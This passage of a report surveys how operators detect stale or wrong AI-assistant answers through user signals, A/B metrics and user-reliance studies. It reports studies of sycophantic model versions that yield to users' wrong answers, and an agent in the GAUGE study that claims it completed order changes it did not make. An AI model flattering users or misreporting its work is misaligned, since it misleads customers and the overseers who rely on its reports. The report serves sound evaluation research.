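| 1–99 | 66% | 87% |

Alarms based on the most users were the most reliable, but accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of users. It dipped between 500 and 999 users, which the researchers attribute to the small number of alarms in those groups. They also tried recent windows of one week and one month, but published results only for the two-week window.

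"Accuracy" here means precision. The annotators saw only the alarms, so nobody knows how many outdated results the method missed. They also judged whether the added term made sense, which is an easier test to pass than whether the original results page was out of date.

### Changes that are not staleness

Before late 2013, most people who searched for "flawless" probably wanted the film of that name. Then Beyoncé released a song with the same title, and many users began adding "beyonce" to the query. The method raised an alarm, although the facts about the film had not changed. Similarly, when the tennis player Novak Djokovic got engaged, people added "fiancee" to his name. A search engine should respond to both changes, but an operator who counted them as stale answers would overestimate the error rate.

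The term users add often helps tell the cases apart. For example, users added "2014" to "when is fastnacht day". The holiday's date changes every year, so the previous year's answer would have been wrong. An added year, version number or new price is better evidence of a stale answer than an added person's name. However, someone may add a year out of habit even when the results are already current.

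Seasonal changes come back each year. People searching for discounts at the US pharmacy chain CVS add "black friday" in November, and the shop's customers probably ask more about returning gifts after Christmas. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier would remove much of this effect, if the operator's logs go back far enough.

Some changes do not come from genuine users. More than 200 apparent users added "agnes corky" to the query "aol mailbox sign in", but only one click followed, on a site whose name included "seotest". The additions were probably an attempt to manipulate search rankings. Kiseleva and colleagues discard an alarm when the rewordings far outnumber the clicks that follow. That rule would be risky for AI answers, because people who get a correct answer on their second attempt can read it without clicking. It would also discard cases where the second attempt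 failed.

### Why the shop would probably miss its own error

A change to the returns policy is much harder to detect than a new edition of a conference. Everyone searching for the 2014 conference knows what year it is, but customers who ask about the returns period don't know that it has changed. The first refused returns come about two weeks after the change, so comparing February with 1–14 March would show no reaction. The next comparison would use March as its reference, which would already include the disputes from the second half of the month.

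Disputes are also few. Of the 1,000 customers who read the wrong answer, 20 went back to the assistant. Even if all 20 did so in one month, they would be 2% of those who asked. If 0.5% of customers had disputed the answer in February, the rise would be 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 questions in each month, ADWIN's two thresholds are 10.6 and 3.7 points, so neither version would raise an alarm.

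A less strict test would work better here. A change from five disputes to 20 would happen by chance less than 0.5% of the time. If the shop monitored 1,000 answers with a 0.5% threshold, it could expect up to five false alarms a month, which staff could check in an afternoon. But at any threshold, the test will miss disputes that the shop has not linked to the chat.

### Grouping questions and answers by meaning

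A search engine can count how users react to the same list of results for the same query. Chatbot users phrase the same question in many ways, and the chatbot may also word the same answer differently, telling one customer "30 days" and another "about a month". The operator therefore has to group questions by meaning and answers by what they claim before comparing reactions over time.

Support tickets can describe the same problem in different words over time. *AvalancheBench* (2026), a test for AI systems that analyse company data, includes a fictional software company whose users get stuck while recovering a two-factor login. Support tickets mention "SMS fallback" before a product release and a "backup code loop" after it. A program that grouped tickets by their words would report that one problem had ended and another had begun. The tickets also name the wrong help document 16% of the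 time, so staff cannot rely on them to find the page that needs correcting.

Grouping answers by overall similarity creates the opposite problem by putting contradictory answers, such as "30 days" and "14 days", in the same group. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) compared pairs of statements by converting their meaning into numbers, and found that contradictions were on average more similar than paraphrases. "The service runs on port 8000" differs from "the service runs on port 8080" by a single number, while a paraphrase may change half the sentence. A safer method stores each claim as a subject, a property and a value, such as "shoes, returns period, 30 days", and treats a different value as a different answer.

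A new model or chat window can also make users reword their questions more often, but it does so on every topic. A new returns policy affects only questions about returns, so comparing those with unrelated questions helps distinguish the two causes.

A customer who writes "the limit has been 14 days since March" gives direct evidence that an answer is out of date, including when the policy changed. Staff can check a single such message against the policy without waiting for a statistical threshold. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (2025) shows how to record the change. Its system stores each rule with a date, and when an expert supplies a newer rule that contradicts an old one, it marks the old one "superseded" and links the two. Customers can be mistaken, so staff should check their corrections before changing a rule.

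### Where the old fact comes from

An outdated answer can come from the model's training data, from an old document the system looked up, or from a stored copy of a page that has since been corrected. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, changed web pages they controlled and then asked AI search services about them. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new page, about 60% of its follow-up answers were still outdated. The answers did not show how old the copy was. An operator who corrects a page should therefore expect complaints to continue for a while, even if the correction was successful.

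Adding the new document without removing the old one is often not enough. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a system that stores two statements about the cyclist Peter Sagan, each naming a different team he rode for. Both match a question about his current team equally well, and across the real facts in the test, similarity search returned the outdated version 53% of the time. Sorting the results by date put the newer statement first but kept the older one, and one of the two models tested then did worse than with unsorted results. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *HoH* that outdated passages lowered the performance of several models by at least 20% even when the current passage was also present.

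An outdated document can even make a model wrong about something it would otherwise answer correctly. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official advice, law, software or platform rules had reversed. Adding one outdated document to questions that models answered correctly unaided made 30% of a Llama model's answers and 37% of a Qwen model's answers wrong. With instructions to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a smaller stress test.

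Putting a date on the document helped only a little. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with two different current dates, one before the rule changed and one after, and the models rarely adjusted their answers. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in at least 47. The shop should therefore label its old page "applies to purchases before 1 March" as well as recording the date it was written.

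### Detecting stale answers without users

Some methods look for outdated answers before anyone complains. The simplest uses how often a fact has changed in the past. If a fact changes on average ρ (rho) times a year, and t years have passed since the model's training data ended, the estimated chance that it has changed is:

probability of change = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. For a football club that replaces its coach every two years on average, ρ is 0.5 per year, so after one year there is a 39% chance that the model's answer is outdated. The formula does not work for a fact that has never changed.

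In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for better evidence inside the models. As a model produces an answer, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a fact had changed since the model's training data ended. They used dated records of who had held positions such as head of government or head coach, and tested the probe on facts left out of its training.

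Across six models, the probe's AUC was between 80% and 93%. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs that the answer was correct averaged between 49% and 56%, close to guessing, because models often repeat an outdated answer with full confidence. For facts that had changed before, the formula based on past changes reached 71% and the probe reached 91%, so the probe is using more than the frequency of change. The probe works less well for facts that rarely appear with dates in training data.

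The researchers simulated an operator who could check only 20% of answers against an outside source. Using the probe to choose which answers to check, the operator found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% using the frequency formula and 45% using a measure of the model's uncertainty. Choosing at random would find about 20%. The largest model in the study had nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Operators who rent a model from another company usually cannot read its internal numbers. The probe is also designed to detect facts that have changed since training, so it may not catch an outdated answer like the shop's "30 days", which comes from a help page the model may never have seen in training.

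Another approach is to answer the question again from current sources. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) uses a language model to pick out questions whose answers change over time, then searches Wikipedia and the web for the latest answer. It does this to find outdated answer keys in AI tests, but an operator's audit sample can have the same problem. This approach suits public facts, but for a private policy the operator needs a source that somebody keeps up to date.

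Large support systems therefore try to control the documents themselves. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that labels each document with the date of the latest refresh and searches only the newest set. AI judges assess whether each answer is faithful to the documents, and the company checks the judges against periodic human labels. In a simulation, fewer than 0.1% of the answers contained claims that the retrieved articles did not support. However, this check would pass the shop's wrong answer, because "30 days" faithfully repeats the help page. Refreshing the collection every night would not help either if nobody had edited the page.

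### Learning from the staff who answer next

No published system appears to detect stale chatbot answers from user behaviour alone. The closest one in use may be Vigil, which Liu, He and Zhang (2026) describe in *Help Without Being Asked*. It suggests answers while customers talk to support staff on ByteDance's cloud platform. If nobody accepts a suggestion, a language model reads the rest of the conversation and compares the suggestion with what the staff member said. The model then keeps the suggestion's source material, adds missing conditions to it, or deletes it if it was outdated or otherwise unsuitable.

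In a test on 300 support sessions with the model that ByteDance runs in practice, an AI judge marked 59% of Vigil's answers as correct with this review step and 41% without it. The review step also removes advice that was too specific and fills in incomplete advice, so the gain does not show how many outdated entries it found. Vigil also keeps an answer if the conversation moves on without discussing it further, so an outdated answer that the customer believed could survive the review.

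The method relies on staff to know the current facts, but they can be wrong too. Stoianov and colleagues describe a tool at T-Tech that checks the claims in human operators' replies against the company's documents and records. In one reply, it found no support for a claim about a 96-hour period for status updates. An unsupported claim may be an operator's mistake or a correct rule that nobody has written down. When the documents don't show which it is, an editor asks the team responsible for the rule. The shop would have to do the same if its staff said "14 days" and the help page had "30 days", because the disagreement alone does not show which figure is out of date.

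## Comparing two versions of a system by user behaviour

A bug in an experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing gave some users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Two of Bing's main long-term goals were a larger share of all web searches and more revenue, so by those measures the faulty version looked much better. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, explain that people had to search again to find what they wanted, and clicked on more ads because the ads now looked better than the results.

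### What random assignment removes

The bug appeared in an A/B test, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares their behaviour. With enough users, the two groups contain similar shares of experts, beginners and sceptics. Both groups also use the system on the same dates, so a holiday or a rival's new product affects them equally. The shop would lose these advantages if it gave everyone a new assistant in December and compared the complaints with November's.

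If users react to errors in the same way in both versions, the signal-rate formula applies to each version with the same reaction rate s and false-alarm rate f. Subtracting one version's formula from the other's gives:

difference in error rates = difference in signal rates / (s − f)

Suppose 11.2% of the old assistant's answers draw a signal, compared with 9.6% of the new one's. If s is 40% and f is 8%, the new assistant's error rate is lower by 1.6 / 32, or five percentage points.

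Random assignment makes the two groups of users similar, but they may still react differently because they see different answers. A more persuasive assistant, for example, could also lower the signal rate to 9.6% while making just as many errors. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) argues that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Labelling one version "new and improved" could therefore affect the comparison even if the answers were identical.

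Comparing only some of the users can undo the benefit of random assignment. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a Bing test of a new ranking method. Users who saw extra links beneath a result visited more often under the new ranking than under the old one, and so did users who saw no such links. Across all users, however, visits did not change significantly. The new ranking showed the links to fewer people. Those who no longer saw them were less active than the average user with links but more active than the average user without, so moving them from the first group to the second raised both averages. The shop would run the same risk if it compared only customers who asked a follow-up question, because a new assistant may change who asks one.

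### Why Bing turned to sessions per user

To find out why more queries were bad news, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly total into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The table uses invented figures to show how worse results can raise the total.

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
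| Normal results | 1,000 | 10 | 2.0 | 20,000 |
| Poor results | 1,000 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 22,800 |

The total number of queries rises by 14% although people use the search engine less often. The experiment fixes the number of users, so that number can't be used to tell which version is better. A fall in queries per session is ambiguous, because people may have found the answer sooner or given up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main measure to increase, assuming that satisfied users come back more often.

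That assumption suits web search, where people always have something to look up and can easily switch to a competitor. It suits the shop less well, because customers can't turn to a competitor for the shop's returns policy, and in customer service more sessions can be a sign of more errors. Twenty customers came back to the assistant because its wrong answer had led to a refused return.

Even in web search, sessions per user rarely changes enough to be useful. Dmitriev and Wu (2016), in *Measuring Metrics*, describe how Bing compares metrics on a collection of past experiments. Two of the scores are:

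binary sensitivity = experiments in which the metric changed significantly / all experiments

label agreement = experiments in which it changed significantly in the right direction / all experiments

For the second score, a panel of experts uses existing metrics, user studies and feedback to decide whether each experiment made the search engine better or worse for users. Of the common metrics that Dmitriev and Wu compared, sessions per user had the lowest label agreement. They suggest this is because few people change search engines during a short experiment. Queries per user and queries per session agreed with the panel more often when the researchers treated a rise as bad, which is consistent with the Bing bug.

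A longer experiment doesn't solve the problem. The margin of error for a percentage change is roughly proportional to:

(standard deviation / mean) / √(number of users)

Running an experiment for longer brings in more users, but it also widens the gap between frequent and occasional visitors. Kohavi and colleagues found that these two effects nearly cancel out for sessions per user, so extra weeks barely make the estimate more precise. To improve precision, the operator has to include more users per day.

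### Microsoft's Session Success Rate

*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive metric called Session Success Rate. Trained judges assessed search sessions from their queries, clicks, reading times and video recordings. Each query and each session received at least two judgements. The researchers then trained models to predict these judgements from behaviour alone, so that Microsoft could score live sessions without video or judges.

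The sample shows why clicks are a poor measure of success. The judges rated 53.2% of the 1,895 abandoned queries as successful (good abandonments) and 6.5% of the 5,009 clicked queries as failed. These percentages are not estimates for ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately oversampled mobile sessions and sessions with several queries, which are harder to interpret.

For a clicked query, the model counts a long visit to the page and little scanning of other results as signs of success. For an abandoned query, it counts time spent on the results page without much scrolling. For both, rewording the query in a way that suggests the user is struggling counts against success. The table gives the balanced accuracy on sessions held out from training.

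| What the model judges | Number | Balanced accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| All queries | 6,904 | 0.75 | 0.50 for always predicting success |
| Abandoned queries | 1,895 | 0.68 | 0.45 for an earlier abandonment rule |
| Whole sessions | 3,216 | 0.68 | 0.50 for always predicting success |

The score for a session is the average over its queries:

Session Success Rate = sum of the query predictions / number of queries in the session

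If a user searches three times and the model predicts that only the last query succeeded, the session scores 1/3. The researchers also tried counting a session as a success if any query succeeded, or if the last one did, but averaging over the queries worked better. The average also reflects wasted effort, so results as poor as those in the Bing bug should lower the score, because most of the extra queries would fail.

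### Agreement with sessions per user

Hwang and colleagues tested Session Success Rate on 12 experiments in which sessions per user had changed significantly. They counted an experiment as agreeing if the metric also changed significantly in the same direction, and as inconclusive if it did not change significantly.

| Type of change | Agrees | Inconclusive | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation of results | 6 | 1 | 0 |
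| Other changes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All experiments | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Both metrics changed significantly in eight experiments, and in seven of them they changed in the same direction. If agreement were as likely as disagreement, the metrics would agree in at least seven of eight experiments only 3.5% of the time. The evidence is weak for changes other than ranking and presentation, because only two experiments tested them and the metrics agreed in just one. The eight experiments also exclude any in which sessions per user did not change significantly, which is when an operator most needs another metric.

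Across a separate set of about 4,000 experiments, Session Success Rate changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. Microsoft could therefore include fewer users in each experiment and run more experiments at once. But greater sensitivity doesn't make a metric more accurate. About 5% of experiments would show a significant change by chance even if none had any effect. Dmitriev and Wu found that measures of how the search engine operates were usually quite sensitive but matched the expert panel's judgements poorly.

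The metric may be mainly useful for preventing hasty decisions. In one ranking experiment, click measures improved, but Session Success Rate showed no significant overall change because the model detected fewer good abandonments. In another, an older click measure got worse while good abandonments increased. Microsoft investigated both changes further instead of immediately launching or rejecting them.

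None of this shows that the answers are correct. The judges looked for signs that a user had succeeded, and sessions per user measures whether people come back. If a customer believes the outdated "30 days" and returns next week to buy a coat, both metrics will probably improve. A convincing false answer could also improve the four engagement measures that *SkillChain* (2026) describes in live tests of a shopping assistant: how many people interact with it, how many scroll to the end of a reply, how long they stay and how many return.

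To compare error rates, the operator also needs a blind review of a random sample of answers from each version, like the one at T-Tech.

### When a new version changes the signals

A new interface can change a metric without changing how well the system serves its users. In one test on Microsoft's MSN site, links opened in a new browser tab instead of the same one, and the home page appeared to load 8.32% more slowly. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that users no longer had to press the back button to return to the page. Those repeat loads had been fast, so without them the average loading time rose.

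In another MSN test, moving a block of links higher up the page increased clicks on it by 74%, but its click rate fell by 40% because the page displayed the block three times as often. The click rate on an AI assistant's sources could fall in the same misleading way if the assistant showed them automatically instead of after a tap. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting the numbers of clicks and displays alongside the rate.

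Sometimes a measured difference between two versions comes only from the logging. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which extra code slightly delayed each click, and users seemed to click more. Some browsers cancel the message that records a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive.

For this reason, Microsoft does not use Session Success Rate when a new version affects whether the system can collect the data the model uses. Automated checks compare the share of this data available in each group. If the shares differ, analysts instead use established metrics or other measures of rewording. Suppose the shop's new assistant shows long answers in a separate window that doesn't record scrolling. The model would have less evidence that customers read the new assistant's answers, and could misclassify satisfied customers as dissatisfied.

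These checks can detect missing data but not a change in what the data mean. A more persuasive assistant would pass them because it would leave the same clicks, reading times and messages in the log. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their metric depends on a stable relationship between behaviour and success, and recommend having people review new samples periodically.

### Making a system worse on purpose

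One way to test whether a metric responds to quality is to make the system worse for some users and see whether the metric changes. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) did this on a large commercial search engine for 47 days in early 2011. They assigned 2.2 million users to two roughly equal groups and gave one group an older, inferior ranking method. For the query "yahoo email", the normal version put the right page first, while the inferior one began with Yahoo's home page, followed by a how-to article and a Wikipedia page.

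Queries per session rose by about 2.5% on the first day and stayed about 1% higher for the first two weeks. Sessions per user also rose for the first three days, then declined, but the decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. Some of the early rise may have been chance. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that even if a change has no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the margin of error that applies after three weeks.

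The timing matters because many operators run shorter tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) measures engagement with new versions of a chat model over one week. A one-week test would have missed the significant fall in sessions in Song and colleagues' experiment, although chat users might react faster or more slowly than search users.

Most users rarely saw a difference in the top three results, so Song and colleagues looked separately at about 10,000 people from the two groups whose first search using one of about 450 badly affected queries came after the third week. Those with the inferior ranking soon made about 5% fewer visits than those with the normal one, and at times up to 20% fewer. They also began to use the search engine for easier tasks, such as finding a site they already knew. These queries rose from about 40% to as much as 64% of their total. Their click rate fell at first, then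 recovered to roughly the other group's level, although the ranking had not improved. An analyst who saw only the click rate might have thought it had.

*Search Engine Evaluation based on Search Engine Switching Prediction* (Arkhipova, Grauer and colleagues, 2015) reports similar tests at the Russian search engine Yandex. One test swapped two random results between the second and ninth positions, and another used a year-old ranking method. The number of sessions per user detected neither change. A model that predicts whether a user has reason to switch to another search engine detected both, as did the abandonment rate.

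In eight experiments, some of which tested improvements, the switching model gave statistically significant correct results in five and no significant wrong results. The abandonment rate was right in four and wrong in one. A version of the switching model that also recorded clicks on ads and special results, such as images, wrongly indicated that one improvement was a deterioration. The researchers attribute this error to including clicks that depend directly on what the page displays.

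A failure to detect a change is harder to interpret if nobody has measured how much worse the system became. *Evaluating Search Engine Relevance With Click-Based Metrics* compared rankings of different quality on a search engine for scientific papers. None of eight usage measures, including reformulation and abandonment, reliably reflected the differences. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) objects that the rankings may have been almost equally good, in which case the measures should not have changed. Mixing results from two rankings in a single list and comparing the clicks each ranking's results received was much more reliable. That method avoids comparing different groups of users, but it doesn't work for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time.

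Deliberately degrading a search engine makes search harder for the people in the experiment. Roughly 1.1 million people received the inferior ranking, and Song and colleagues do not mention asking for their consent. In one of their examples, a user looking for a free credit report needed three queries to reach a page that a user with the normal ranking found with one. The effects can also outlast the experiment. Kohavi and colleagues describe a 47-day Bing test, possibly the same one, after which visits took about three weeks to recover. Three months after another experiment, in which a bug gave users a very bad experience, visits had not fully recovered.

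The Register's *Former Facebooker alleges Meta drained users' batteries to test apps* (2023) reports a dispute over similar tests. George Hayward, a former data scientist at Meta, alleged that the company fired him for refusing to run "negative tests" that would drain users' phone batteries. He worried that people might be unable to call for help in an emergency. His lawsuit included what he said was an internal guide to such tests. According to the guide, slowing down links made users more likely to comment, most of all when the delay was two seconds. As with the Bing bug, a worse product raised a measure of engagement. Hayward withdrew the suit because his contract required arbitration, and Meta said his claims were "without merit".

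According to the title of *Critical Condition*, a study of attitudes to corporate experiments, people don't dislike an experiment more than they dislike its worst condition. If so, an A/B test between two acceptable versions should cause little offence, but a degradation test may cause more because it includes a version that the company itself considers bad.

The search experiments above made results less relevant, but did not test how people react to false answers that look right. To test that on live customers, the shop would have to mislead some of them. If it kept telling a random half "30 days" after discovering the mistake, it could compare the two groups cleanly, but more customers would have returns refused. A less harmful option is to use data from past accidents. Bing's collection of old experiments includes some with bugs that hurt users, and Dmitriev and Wu can test a new metric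 on those logs without exposing anyone to the bugs again.

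## Wrong answers that users accept and right answers they reject

In experiments, volunteers readily accepted false answers from an AI assistant. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and let them consult an assistant whose advice was sometimes wrong. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the assistant followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

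If every rejection of the advice were treated as a sign that it was wrong, about 20% of wrong answers would be flagged, along with about 7% of right ones. An operator would detect fewer of the wrong answers, because users can reject an answer without typing anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises all three of Shaw and Nave's experiments, reports that consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

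### Errors that users cannot judge

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used those answers. The participants ranked survival equipment, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The errors included false admission prices and a claim that sneezing flushes out "cells" instead of particles. If a participant questioned an error, the chatbot defended it.

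Some participants, though only nine, hesitated and asked follow-up questions but still adopted the wrong answer. In a log, such a conversation looks like a success because it contains a doubt, an explanation and an apparent agreement. Counting copying as approval would have been just as misleading, because in the trip-planning task the people who kept the most errors also copied the most. They typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while more careful participants did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards.

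Users also notice some kinds of error more easily than others. When students described false statements in AI answers, they mostly mentioned invented citations and facts. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) suggests that this is because these are easier to detect than flawed reasoning, which users need knowledge of the subject to spot. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 14% of participants did not know whether such errors had ever affected them. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

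Making answers easy to check does not solve the problem. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual questions and showed each person three right and three wrong chatbot answers, with a web search button underneath. A browser extension recorded which other pages they opened. For every question, 82 people consulted a page that wasn't AI-generated, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots checked less, but whether an answer was right or wrong made no detectable difference to how often people checked it. Opening another page would have been useless as a signal of error because its reaction and false-alarm rates were nearly equal.

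Participants who said they knew the subject were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

### Citations, explanations and a friendly tone

A citation can make people trust an answer more even if they never look at it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Participants saw either no citations, one or five. For some of them, the links were random ones taken from other people's questions.

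Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. Participants checked the links on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering the mouse over a link counted as checking. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, which fits the idea that people look at sources when they already have doubts. The researchers did not mark the answers as right or wrong, so the study can't show how many errors participants missed because of the citations.

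*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) did use answers known to be right or wrong, in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources and self-contradictory explanations made them rely less on wrong answers. The two studies are compatible if sources help the people who open them and reassure everyone else.

Explanations can also remove a signal that an answer is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such experiments, notes that explanations reduced follow-up questions while increasing reliance on wrong answers. An operator who counted follow-ups as a sign of trouble would have mistaken the drop for an improvement. The review also describes an experiment in which people found AI-based search more satisfying than ordinary search even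 when it led them to less accurate decisions.

Confident wording has a similar effect. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that AI "carries few markers of doubt". Blanchard and colleagues cite work in which users' confidence came closer to the model's accuracy when researchers matched the wording of explanations to the model's actual confidence. General warnings seem to do less. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

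Yazan and colleagues tested the effect of tone by having a chatbot rewrite the same answers with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" The friendly version roughly doubled the odds that someone would agree with a wrong answer, after adjustment for other differences between participants. Agreement with right answers also rose, and participants' accuracy fell slightly when the chatbot was wrong, but both changes could have been due to chance.

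### Answers that agree with the user

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one language model on questions where a user kept arguing for a wrong answer. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, told two others to flatter the user mildly or strongly, and left the fourth unchanged. The version told to put accuracy first still had the right answer at the end in 82% of cases, compared with 60% for the unchanged model, 45% for the mildly flattering version and 9% for the strongly flattering one.

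In a separate experiment, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. The version built for accuracy scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the unchanged model, and people found it less respectful and less trustworthy. They exchanged about as many messages with it as with the unchanged model, so conversation length would not have revealed their lower satisfaction.

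This does not prove that people prefer false answers, because the policy questions had no correct answer and the accuracy figures come from a different test. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have objected to how it disagreed. But an operator who chose between these versions by satisfaction alone would have rejected the one least likely to give in to a mistaken user.

Other experiments also found that users like flattery, up to a point. Participants in both studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), moderate validation improved people's opinion of an AI, but heavy flattery lowered it again. Many participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) became suspicious of a chatbot that both complimented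 them and adopted their views. Naveed and Fain's flattering versions scored no better than the unchanged model, which already sided with users' stated opinions more than 70% of the time. Ordinary agreeableness is probably a greater problem for operators than obvious flattery, because users are less likely to notice it.

### Failures that come to light later

No experiment appears to have varied only the time it takes people to discover an error. However, *GAUGE*, a study by Amazon researchers (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), shows how a failed task can look successful at the end of a conversation, before the customer can discover the error. In one example, a customer asks an AI agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple. The agent reports that it has made both changes, and the customer leaves satisfied, but one of the orders never changed. A real customer would find out when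 the parcel arrived.

AI models played the customers in this test, which covers requests to a shop and an airline. Each customer had a set goal, so a mostly automatic check of the company's records could establish whether the agent had achieved it. Three people who did not know the outcomes then rated 150 of the conversations on a seven-point scale. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations with an average rating of at least 5.

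The researchers also had AI models rate about 3,700 conversations with 25 versions of agents from six companies. One rater saw only what the customer would have seen. Another also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, such as its changes to an order, and judged whether the agent had followed policy and solved the problem.

| Rater | Failures among conversations rated satisfactory | Failures among all conversations | AUC |
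|---|---|---|---|
| Three people reading the conversation | 57.5% | 57.3% | 44% |
| AI model reading only the conversation | 32.7% | 40.2% | 49% |
| AI model that also saw the goal and actions | 20.0% | 40.2% | 73% |

The panel's satisfaction with a conversation did not indicate whether the agent had done its job. The 57.5% figure is based on only 40 satisfying conversations and has a margin of error of about 15 points, but the ratings of all 150 conversations support the same conclusion. The panel's scores for respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return were no more informative.

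The AI judge that saw the agent's actions did much better. Its advantage was smaller on the panel's 150 conversations, where 47.6% of the conversations it accepted had failed. An operator could give a similar judge the action logs from live traffic, but would have to infer each customer's goal from the conversation.

People also gave high ratings to incorrect maths tutoring. Of 31 conversations rated at least 8 out of 10, 12 (38.7%) were incorrect. In one, the problem involved 11 players who each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330, and received 10 out of 10. The paper does not give the share of all tutoring conversations that were wrong, so we can't tell whether highly rated conversations were correct more often than average.

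Bodhwani and colleagues then made one agent worse on purpose by limiting the length of its replies, the number of steps it could take or the number of errors it could make before stopping. Its success rate fell from 0.66 to 0.05, but the panel's average rating, calculated from the published figures for each version, fell only from about 3.8 to 3.3 out of 7.

That average hides a difference among the four crippled versions. Three had tight limits on reply length, so readers could probably see that messages broke off, and all three were rated lower than any of the eight working versions. The fourth could write normally but had to stop after six steps. It never completed a task, yet it scored 4.64, higher than all but one of the working versions. The panel seems to have noticed when text was cut off but not when a task was left unfinished.

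GAUGE has two limitations that probably exaggerate the gap between satisfaction and success. The raters had no orders of their own at stake, and the researchers told them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". The researchers also chose the 150 conversations to include many failures, so the 57% is not an estimate of how often customer-service agents fail. The study is good evidence against relying on ratings from the end of a chat, but it does not test later signals, such as repeat contact.

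### Right answers that draw complaints

Suppose 60 of the shop's customers ask, 20 days after buying something, whether they can still return it. While the help page is out of date, the assistant says yes and hardly anyone objects. After staff correct the page, the assistant says no, and 30 of the 60 argue or ask for a person. Complaints in the chat rise because the assistant's answer is now correct. Fewer customers make a wasted trip to the counter, but the chat log doesn't record that. A one-week A/B test of the two pages could easily favour the outdated one.

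No published study seems to measure how often correct refusals like this provoke complaints or escalation. But Peng and colleagues found complaints about justified refusals in chatbot logs, and Naveed and Fain's results suggest that disagreement lowers ratings even when the model is polite.

People also reject correct answers because they doubt the system. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, including when it was right. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with a chatbot, includes a similar case of a user rejecting correct help.

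The shop can use a separate false-alarm rate for refusals and record what staff decide after each complaint. If staff check the policy and uphold the refusal, the complaint was about the rule. If they find that the rule didn't apply, the assistant was wrong. A refund alone doesn't show that the assistant was wrong, because staff sometimes make exceptions to keep a customer happy. The shop shouldn't ignore complaints about refusals altogether, since customers who are wrongly refused will complain in much the same words as those who are rightly refused.

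### Differences between groups of users

Some people complain more readily than others about the same quality of service. Bodhwani and colleagues gave their simulated customers different personalities. Agents solved 38% of problems for both anxious customers and sceptical bargainers, but the AI-generated satisfaction scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points out of 7. Real customers may differ by more or less than this.

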